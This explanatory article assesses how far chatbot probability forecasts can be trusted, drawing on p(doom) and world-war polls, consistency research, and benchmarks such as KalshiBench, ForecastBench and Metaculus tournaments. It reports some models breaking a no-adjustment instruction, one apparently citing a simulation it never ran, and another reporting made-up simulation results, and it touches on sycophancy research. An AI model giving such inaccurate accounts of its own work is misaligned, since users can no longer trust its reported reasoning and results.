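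One of those votes came from GPT-OSS 120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Its answer started from a base rate of two such wars in the last 200 years. If that rate continued, the chance of another over 75 years would be about 53%. The answer then gave a reasonable argument that nuclear deterrence and the destructiveness of total war had made a repeat unlikely. Next, it attributed an estimate of "a few‑percent chance per decade" to experts on nuclear conflict and converted this to roughly 4–8% over eight decades. That conversion is wrong, because a risk of 3% a decade comes to about 22%. The lower figure would make sense if most nuclear conflicts caused fewer than 100 million casualties, but the answer doesn't include that argument.

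Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, retrieved a published estimate of about 18% for a war with more than 130 million deaths by 2100. Its written reasoning was that the probability should be "modestly higher" because the question also covered smaller wars, but its vote was for 4–8%.

The two models' votes agreed, but neither model's explanation led to the range it chose. An explanation next to a percentage is more text generated by the same process, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the number.

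Models can also look more independent than they are when they draw on the same published estimates. In Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity*, five of six models ended up at 10%. Three of the five, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, cited the same surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, so their agreement partly reflects those researchers' answers.

### A p(doom) worked through

In another poll, Opper told each chatbot to build its own mathematical model of catastrophe from advanced AI, use only original estimates, and report the result without adjusting it afterward. One chatbot, Trinity Large Thinking, used a *hazard rate*, the chance that something happens in a given year.

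It assumed that human-level AI arrives at a rate of 0.15 a year. It then gave three risk factors (too little alignment research, unpredictable hardware and malicious use) values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25, and multiplied them to get a 0.015 chance that a system is unsafe. Finally, it assumed a 0.5 chance that an unsafe system causes a global catastrophe. The yearly hazard is

0.15 × 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.001125.

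The chance of getting through one year is therefore 0.998875. The chance of getting through 100 years is that number raised to the 100th power, or about 0.894, which leaves a 10.6% chance of catastrophe within a century.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs and the structure of the calculation are guesses. Nobody has data that favors 0.015 over 0.03. The 0.15 started as the rate at which human-level AI first arrives, then became the rate at which risky systems keep arriving for 100 years. If the danger comes only once, with the first system, the same inputs give 0.75%. Multiplying the three risk factors assumes that all three must go wrong for a system to be unsafe. If any one were enough, the chance would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 58%.

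| Assumption | Catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| As the model calculated it | 10.6% |
| Chance of an unsafe system doubled to 0.03 | 20% |
| Only the first system is dangerous | 0.75% |
| Any one risk factor is enough | 99% |

The multiplication does give 10.6%, but the decimal is meaningless in a forecast. The model instead reported "roughly 7%", after applying "a modest uncertainty factor" to avoid "over-precision". That figure isn't the middle of its stated interval, 5–15%, either. The prompt had forbidden such adjustments. Grok 4 broke the same rule, raising its result from 7.8% to 12% with an extra term that it did not show.

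Sometimes the arithmetic is wrong. GPT-5.5 pro reported about 1% over 30 years, but its own formula and inputs give about 24%. Another model, o4-mini, cited a simulation in which 60% of runs ended in disaster, but there is reason to doubt that it ran one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability problem that required simulation. Without a way to run code, the model set up the problem correctly but reported made-up simulation results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

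### What moves the number

Asking the same model the same question again usually changes the answer little. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS 120B for probabilities about the next day's stock returns, five times per question, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make 6,075 forecasts three times each, and only about 4% of the variation came from repetition. Sampling noise is the easiest kind of error to measure and was one of the smallest in these studies, so the steady answers Newsweek's reporters got from Grok were to be expected.

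Changing the model makes a much larger difference. Answers to Opper's first-principles question ranged from 1% (GPT-5.5 pro) to 64% (DeepSeek V3.2). Changing the prompt can matter as much. When Opper asked DeepSeek V3.2 to weigh arguments on both sides instead of building a mathematical model, its answer was 10–20%, even though the two prompts described the same risk in nearly the same words.

Small changes in wording have milder effects. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions with four models from 2024. With a plain request, forecasts were on average 13 points away from 50%. A prompt that asked for Bayesian reasoning (starting from a prior probability and updating it on evidence) raised that average to 20 points, and a warning against anchoring on initial numbers lowered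 it to 12. The Bayesian prompt significantly reduced accuracy. No prompt significantly improved it, although those that mentioned base rates seemed to help slightly.

The answer format also affects the percentage. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues found stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of five. When Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers at the very ends of the scale dropped by 6 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. A list of ranges can also suggest an answer. In the world war poll, 4–8% and 8–16% were the middle two of eight options, and one model defended 8–16% as "a prudent middle ground", which describes the range's position among the options, not the likelihood of war.

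The wording of a question can also shift the answer. Jhang gave models a new piece of information about an everyday situation, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 setups, the first version moved the probability further, by 2 to 9 points. Trusting hearsay less is sensible, but a prompt that states a disputed claim as fact, as the Grok prompt about Trump did, is likely to shift the probability more than one that reports it as an allegation.

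Models also respond to the user's own opinion. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and found that the user's opinion could sway all of them. How confidently the user stated the opinion was among the strongest factors, while the user's claimed expertise mattered little. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a source presented as reliable contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. Both studies tested factual claims rather than forecasts. The user's opinion could have more influence on a forecast, because there is no established fact yet to contradict it.

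Even irrelevant remarks in a prompt can affect a chatbot's answers. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their stock questions, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the notes made the answers contradict each other more, and the gut feeling was among those with the largest effect. Some of this effect may fade as models improve. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews earlier work that found larger models and reasoning models were less prone to anchoring.

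### When the numbers contradict each other

Researchers can't yet score a forecast for 2100, but they can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must sum to 100%. An event also can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one. For example, any war that starts before 2030 also starts before 2035. If a set of answers breaks such a rule, at least one of them is wrong.

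Two of Opper's p(doom) polls allow a small consistency check. *What is your p(doom)* asked about extinction *or* permanent disempowerment, and *Chance AI ends humanity* asked about extinction alone, which can't be more likely. Claude Opus 4.6 chose 26–50% for the broader event and 10% for the narrower one, which is consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 1–10% and then 10%. Those answers are consistent only if the first probability was at the very top of its range, with almost no chance of disempowerment without extinction. The second poll had no option between 3% and 10%, which may be part of the reason Gemini chose 10%.

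Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten such rules into a test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each contradiction by the profit someone could make from it. If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, a bettor can sell it a one-dollar contract on each party for 60 cents. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, which guarantees a profit. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

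Paleka and colleagues counted a contradiction as a failure when it was at least as bad as giving the two parties 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the yes/no check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions written from news articles. It failed about as often when the second question was only a paraphrase of the first. When one event implied another, as with deadlines, it failed on only 27% of the forecasting-site questions and 18% of the news questions.

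Newer models still have the problem. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 web search and a prompt telling it to be a well-calibrated forecaster. Its probabilities for "yes" and "no" should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by about 22 points (the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight). If the model gave "yes" 40%, a miss of that size would mean it gave "no" 38% or 82% instead of 60%. When several outcomes were possible and exactly one had to happen, the total was off by about 47 points.

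The contradictions arise mainly because the model answers each question without access to its other answers. Filbry and colleagues tested three models with questions in separate chats and in a single chat. In separate chats, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate fell to 10%, and Google's smaller Gemma 4 failed in one of 30 scenarios. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS 120B became almost perfectly consistent when given all 14 related questions at once. This may also explain why most models did very well on consistency in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared probabilities for outcomes listed under a single event.

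People who share screenshots ask their questions in separate chats. One person asks whether a ceasefire will hold, another asks whether it will collapse, and both may share genuine screenshots showing 60%. Anyone can check this by asking the opposite question in a new chat.

Consistency is some evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, and Andrews and Sarkar found that 15 models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures. But a forecaster who answers 50% to everything will always pass the yes/no check. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did not reliably improve.

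People contradict themselves too. Andrews and Sarkar note that incoherent human judgments are well documented, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often ignore base rates. That doesn't make all human forecasts worthless. A contradiction shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one or by how much. If a model's forecasts have scored well, it is still a useful forecaster despite some incoherence, as a person would be.

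A model's reasoning can also contain real information that its final percentage reflects poorly. Yuan and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This shrank the contradictions between the forecasts by more than 80% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the second model saw only the questions and percentages, the score improved by 2.7%. The original percentages had not fully reflected the evidence in the reasoning, much as Sonar Pro's vote did not reflect the 18% it had found.

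## How well calibrated are chatbot probabilities on questions that have been settled?

Researchers have scored language models' probabilities against the outcomes of many thousands of settled questions, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. In a *bare chat answer*, the model has only the question and whatever it learned in training. A *model with search* reads recent news before answering. A *forecasting system* has fixed prompts, searches repeatedly and usually averages many answers, sometimes from several models. By the summer of 2026, the best forecasting systems were roughly level with the best human forecasters. Bare models, on questions from prediction markets, did only slightly better than answering 50% every time.

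### What makes a test fair

The safest test is to record a model's probabilities before the events and then wait. This can take months, so researchers often run a *backtest* instead, putting settled questions to a model whose training data ends before the answers were known. If the data runs later, the model may reproduce the outcome from its training data rather than forecast it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of the Federal Reserve's statements from 2021. A model trained on the following year's commentary can predict that inflation is about to rise without inferring it from the statements. Telling a model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to answer as if the outcomes were unknown.

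In a backtest, a model can also infer an answer it has never seen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a researcher in 2025 who asks a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question already has an answer can work out that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in a widely used 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of another dataset. Questions written afterward from news articles have a related flaw, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One was about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask in advance.

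Search makes leaks harder to prevent. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results leaned toward American politics, although the date had no special meaning there until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Another search returned a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Official training cutoffs are unreliable too. GPT-4o denied knowing about anything after October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the plan in October.)

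Comparing models with people is also difficult because many test questions come from forecasting sites that publish the crowd's current estimate. A model that finds this number can match the crowd by copying it. Luck also affects leaderboard rankings. If many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American election, a forecaster who treated one result as certain had about an even chance of scoring very well. With dozens of entrants, the top one is likely to be somewhat less accurate than its score suggests.

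Brier scores from different tests are not comparable. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time, but 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. A score of 0.10 may therefore reflect excellent forecasting or easy questions. The useful comparison is between a chatbot's score and that of a person, a market or the base rate on the same questions.

Paleka and colleagues showed that these flaws could have inflated results, but not that they had inflated any particular one. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), recommends that researchers list whatever leaks remain. Live tests avoid most of these problems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one forecasting system, identifies three major tests that keep adding new questions. Two of them, ForecastBench and the Metaculus series, have run long enough to show a trend.

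### KalshiBench: five models without the news

KalshiBench, which Nel published in December 2025, tested something close to bare chat answers. He started with 1,531 settled questions from the Kalshi exchange, kept those that closed after October 1, 2025, and drew 300 at random, all of which closed within a 46-day period. Most were about sports, politics or entertainment. He gave the models each question and its resolution rules but no news, and prompted them to reason about base rates and to "be calibrated", which is more help than most users give. October 1 was meant to be after every model's training cutoff, but two of the cutoffs were sometime in October, so those models may have seen a few of the outcomes in training.

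| Model | Correct yes/no answers | Average confidence | Wrong when over 90% confident | Published Brier score | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 21% | 0.227 | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 79% | 31% | 0.347 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 82% | 32% | 0.346 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 28% | 0.433 | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 15% | 0.339 | 0.284 |

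A 5% chance of "yes" counts here as 95% confidence in "no". All five models were overconfident, Claude by about 5 points on average, DeepSeek by 9, and the others by 12 to 16. When the models were over 90% confident, they were wrong between about one time in seven and one time in three, while a calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than one time in ten. Their accuracy was also less impressive than it looks, since anyone who answered "no" to every question would have been right 60% of the time.

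The last two columns are unreliable for every model except Claude. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but the same prompt ended by describing confidence as the chance of being correct. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, and his tables show that it gave a number of 50 or more with at least 230 of those answers, so those numbers were almost certainly its confidence in "no". The scoring treated each number as the probability of "yes", so a correct "no" with 95% confidence counted as a 95% forecast of something that didn't happen and added 0.90 to the total instead of 0.0025. The same mismatch affected at least about half of Qwen's "no" answers, two-thirds of Kimi's and more than three-quarters of DeepSeek's. For Claude, it is certain in only 14 of 191.

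This also explains the most alarming number in the paper, a reported accuracy of 34% for GPT-5.2 when it gave 90% or more. The 34% is actually the share of those events that happened. Its yes/no answers at that level of confidence were right 72% of the time, which is poor but not worse than chance.

Claude's results are the reliable ones. Its Brier score of 0.227 was slightly better than the 0.24 that anyone could have scored by giving the base rate as the probability for every question. It gave 20 events a probability of 90% or more, and 14 of them happened. It gave 36 events less than 10%, and seven happened, compared with about two expected from its probabilities. The published calibration error of 0.120 somewhat overstates the problem, because outcomes in small groups rarely match the probabilities exactly. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same percentages on 300 questions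 would have an expected error of about 0.06.

Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly because GPT-5.2 had the highest calibration error after using about nine times as many tokens as Claude. That error is largely an artifact of the scoring. The three models he labels as having extra reasoning were still the most overconfident, but they come from different companies than the other two and differ in many other ways. Metaculus made a better comparison by running the same models with and without high reasoning settings, using one prompt and one news service, on about 300 questions in early 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 points with high reasoning and 6.5 without, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 and 6.2. The margins of error overlap, but these results do not suggest that reasoning makes forecasts worse.

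### ForecastBench: models against superforecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares models with *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *market questions* from Polymarket, Metaculus and similar sites, and half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The organizers accept only forecasts made before the answers are known. For market questions, the prompt normally includes the market's price from ten days before the deadline.

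*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, found that the best models of the time did worse than superforecasters. The median forecast from ordinary members of the public came second on the leaderboard, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model, but a year later the public had fallen to 22nd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. One reader of the post objected that this compared a single model's answer with the median of a group of experts, which is usually better than any one expert's forecast. The objection is reasonable, and most forecasting systems now address it by averaging several forecasts.

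In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from human superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which depend less on looking up data.

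A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The data fit equal accuracy well, but they would also fit a modest lead for either side, so "indistinguishable" here does not mean the two were shown to be equal. The institute says in its caveats that the results support parity better than a win for AI.

The human forecasts in the comparison come from thirty-nine superforecasters who made them once, in July 2024. The institute has since used statistical adjustments to carry their scores forward. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their estimates, and that these people did little of either. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. But the institute accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human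 round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's other objection is about copying. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. In Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts asks how well an entrant would have done by handing the price straight back. ForecastBench now reports a *Brier Index*, which turns the Brier score into a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is what constant answers of 50% would earn. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

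| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, from July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Repeating the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same, without the price | 51.5 |
| Always 50% | 50 |

The two rows for ForecastBench's own runs are medians from runs without news or averaging. These runs are the closest in this test to a bare chat answer, though they cover models of various ages. Without the market price, the models did barely better than a coin flip. With it, they improved by about 16 points, but they would have done better still by repeating the price unchanged. The markets led partly because traders can read the day's news and these models could not. Half of the market questions also had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so the price often came close to giving the answer.

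Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have done significantly better than the market price if tested alone. Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because other people had singled them out beforehand. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was leading this same leaderboard, so luck may still have helped it. The superforecasters' small lead over the market is better evidence of skill, although it is based on 57 questions.

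### Metaculus: bots against professionals

Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting programs, or bots, since 2024. Outside developers enter their own bots, and Metaculus adds bots that give each major model the same prompt and a summary of the news. Ten experienced forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer some of the same questions, and the bots have no access to their answers. In spring 2026 there were 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the Pros also answered. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March 15.

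The main comparison is between the median forecast of the ten Pros and that of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on questions the two groups don't share, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to the actual outcome. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%.

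| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

For a year the bots made no visible progress against the Pros, but then the gap nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on December 1 that the Pros were still ahead in the latest season, but only slightly (p = 0.935). In spring the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots made up most of the difference by winning some of their questions by larger margins.

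Individual Pros kept more of their lead, but it still shrank. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring. Only four did in summer, when bots held four of the top ten places.

The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone, shows how much the type of AI matters. In spring 2026, a Metaculus bot that combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service came 33rd out of 1,130 humans. That sounds excellent, but many entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of them, it also ranked 33rd, in the lower half. Specialized systems did much better. In the summer Cup's standings on August 20, which de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reproduces, a bot called laertes was first, Cassi's system fourth and another company's fifth. Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete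 with the best human forecasters, and he says he has changed his mind. (He also works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.)

These tournaments measure overall accuracy, so a good score is not by itself proof of good calibration.

### What search and averaging add

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of search, averaging and further training on a model's forecasts. Their system searched for news, had a model reason about the articles, and averaged several forecasts. On their questions, GPT-4 alone had a Brier score of about 0.21. Adding search and averaging lowered it to about 0.19, and further training lowered it to 0.179. Search gave most of the improvement, but the full system was still well short of the human crowd, which scored 0.149. The study was also a backtest, and Paleka and colleagues later found that its dataset included questions that had resolved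 early.

Search seems to matter even more for newer systems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score in a live test was 3.6 times as large without search. With search, the system scored about 0.10 on 64 live markets, too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus. In an earlier backtest it scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111, but the review cautions against treating such backtests as proof that AI has caught up.

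Access to recent news doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities, however. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) tested models with search tools on 265 questions. A small model that the researchers trained for forecasting had a calibration error of 0.128. Even Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models in the comparison, had a higher error. Before that training, the small model's error was 0.185 with search. In separate runs, it was 0.170 with neither search nor a market price, and 0.099 when the model could see the price. The runs differed in other ways too, so the comparison is loose, but the market price appears to have helped calibration far more than search did.

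Ding and colleagues found something similar in forecasts for the 2026 World Cup, using four models that could all search the web. The models mostly made the same predictions, and none beat the bookmaker, but their calibration differed sharply. A reader who knows that a chatbot searched the web still doesn't know how far to trust a 70% probability it gives.

The parts of a forecasting system other than the model add a further, smaller gain. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best systems beat a simple bot with the same kind of model by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equalled roughly nine months of progress. Successful developers reported calling a model about 28 times per question, split between research, forecasting, criticism and averaging, while unsuccessful ones reported about seven calls. This doesn't prove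 that more calls help, because better developers may do more of everything, but 86% of the winners combined several forecasts.

Averaging also has limits. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. In summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.1, against −0.3 for the ten best. Taking the middle answer from many chatbots therefore does not replace knowing which ones forecast well. Recalibration, a statistical correction that adjusts a system's probabilities to fit its past record, adds a modest gain.

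| Set-up | What it has | Evidence from live questions or questions after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chat answer | The question and training data | Claude slightly better than the base rate on KalshiBench; median of 51.5 on ForecastBench, where 50 is a coin flip |
| Model with search | Recent news, sometimes market prices | Level with active human forecasters, but behind the best; calibration varies |
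| Forecasting system | Repeated search, averaging and often recalibration | About level with superforecasters and Pros |

The middle row is less clean than it looks, because Metaculus's simple bots combine five forecasts for each question.

The model also matters, though newer models are not always better. With the same prompt and news source in spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 8.6. OpenAI's o3, released a year earlier, was almost level with GPT-5.2. The margins of error are wide, so the true order could be different. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and GPT-5.2's record is at best a rough guide to theirs.

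Betting real money is a harder test, because traders profit only if their estimates are more accurate than the market price. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models traded on Kalshi with real funds. Only one run had made a profit by the time of the report, gaining 10.9% over 23 days, and that model won 55% of its settled bets. The other runs' losses don't show that their probabilities were useless, because a well-calibrated forecaster can still lose to people who know slightly more, particularly after fees.

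### The forecasting system and the chat window

Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. This claim goes a little further than the latest Metaculus result, in which the Pros remained narrowly ahead. Still, the best systems deserve to be called forecasters because, unlike most pundits in the news, they state probabilities for defined events before the deadline and under a fixed identity, and other people score them.

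A system that reads every available source, including market prices, and gives well-calibrated probabilities is forecasting well. The usual objection is that these systems lean on those prices, which is a fair reason to doubt that they add much where a busy market already exists. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters did better, and before the September 2025 meeting they held at 100% for a rate cut that the market put in the low 90s. But Superforecasters on ForecastBench had the market price too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

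Almost none of this record comes from asking a chatbot a single question. Alexander thinks that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems and will match top humans by the end of 2026. He may be right about the models, but even tests of "plain" models use prompts that contain far more than a typical chat question. Metaculus's standard prompt includes background on the question, the exact resolution criteria, today's date and many paragraphs of news. It also includes instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each outcome could come about, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

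Sometimes a one-off reply will still be good. If the chatbot searches, finds a busy prediction market and repeats the price, as with the 22% that Grok-2 gave Cardinal Tagle, its number is about as reliable as the market, because the forecast is the traders'. If it adjusts the price, ForecastBench's own runs suggest that this is more likely to hurt than help. If it doesn't search at all, its answer may overlook an event that has already happened, as when two chatbots treated Pope Francis as still alive.

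The mismatch is largest for high percentages. A chatbot's bare answer of 95% hasn't been through the checks that forecasting systems often use. Before giving 95%, these systems have often compared several answers and searched for reasons the forecast might be wrong. Many developers also cap their systems' probabilities, because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains.

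## Does that record cover the questions people quote?

The record covers some of these questions, such as who will win a tournament or an election. Nobody has scored language models on whether a president is secretly compromised or whether AI will end humanity. The best forecasting systems now match superforecasters on benchmarks, but that supports a quoted number only to the extent that its question resembles the benchmark questions.

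### Good at geopolitics, bad at finance

Even on questions that resolve within months, skill in one subject is a poor guide to skill in another. Karkar and Chopra took 150 of the 392 questions they had kept, 25 on each of six subjects, and put them to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models could not search. They had to argue both sides before answering yes or no and giving a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers then asked everything again, adding up to ten news excerpts from before the date when someone had written the question. These are the average shares of correct answers across the four models:

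| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. With 25 questions per subject, each question is worth four points, and the same lucky or unlucky choice of questions affected all the models, so many of the changes in the last column could be noise. The 38-point gap between geopolitics and finance is less likely to be luck. But the geopolitics score may overstate the models' skill, because if most of those questions resolved as no, a model could do well by predicting that nothing would happen.

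Overall accuracy was about the same with news (62%) as without it (64%), but news misled the models on some questions. One model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, then changed its answer after reading about "record highs". Headlines about tariffs on China probably reaching 150% also turned a correct answer into a wrong one, although the question required a government to impose them by a deadline. On a question about when an academic program called MATS would open applications, the excerpts led the model to answer about the Mid-America Trucking Show. These models had only the results of a single query, whereas forecasting systems that search repeatedly have a chance to catch such mistakes.

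Calibration also varied by subject. Without news, GPT-5's expected calibration error was 0.09 on geopolitics and 0.26 on sports, and Claude's was 0.12 and 0.33. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily show an error of 0.15 on 25 questions by chance.

GPT-4.1's calibration results are unusable, apparently because of the same mix-up that spoiled most of the KalshiBench scores. It answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, yet its Brier score on those questions was 0.40. If its numbers had been probabilities of "yes" that agreed with its answers, the score could have been no worse than 0.34.

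### Questions that can't enter a benchmark

People who build benchmarks need answers, and they need them soon. All the KalshiBench questions closed within 46 days. A question therefore qualifies by having the features that the most widely shared questions lack:

| Question as people ask it | Obstacle to scoring it | Related question that someone could score |
|---|---|---|
| Is Trump a Putin-compromised asset? | Undefined term, hidden fact | Will a named inquiry reach that conclusion by a set date? |
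| Will there be a world war this century? | No final answer until 2100 | Will deaths in a given conflict rise next quarter? |
| Will AI end humanity? | No precedent, and nobody left to record a yes | Will an AI system pass a given test by December? |

Hidden facts pose a problem beyond the wait for an answer. When an event resolves, later articles report the outcome, so a model's training data contains the correction along with the speculation. If nobody ever settles a suspicion, the data contains no such correction. A model could therefore be well calibrated on everything that resolves and badly wrong about secret agents, and its record would not show the error.

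An event without precedent has no obvious base rate. Someone estimating the risk of extinction from AI could start from past technologies that people expected to end the world, none of which did. Or they could start from species that met a more capable competitor, many of which fared badly. The choice largely determines the estimate, and a good record of forecasting elections doesn't show which choice is right.

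Agreement among chatbots can't replace a track record on these questions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models one survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published opinion, as some did in Opper's polls, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

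### Decades ahead

There is little evidence about how accurate people's long-range forecasts are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and learned little from them, because many were too vague to judge and the forecasters had rarely stated their confidence as a number.

The best exception comes from Tetlock, who asked professionals for such numbers in 1988 and 1997 and scored them in 2022. In Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, the forecasters gave the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others, and over the longer periods they comfortably beat both the base rate and a forecast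 of no change. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that in the 25-year forecasts, the specialists would have given a country that went nuclear a higher chance than one that didn't about 97% of the time.

So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became nuclear powers. When the 1997 group forecast border changes, the specialists did no better than anyone else, and accuracy fell 2.5 times as fast over longer time horizons. The proliferation specialists' advantage would also have vanished if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, which is the kind of event people ask chatbots about. The 1997 group did forecast the use of nuclear weapons over the next 100 years,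 but that question won't resolve until 2097.

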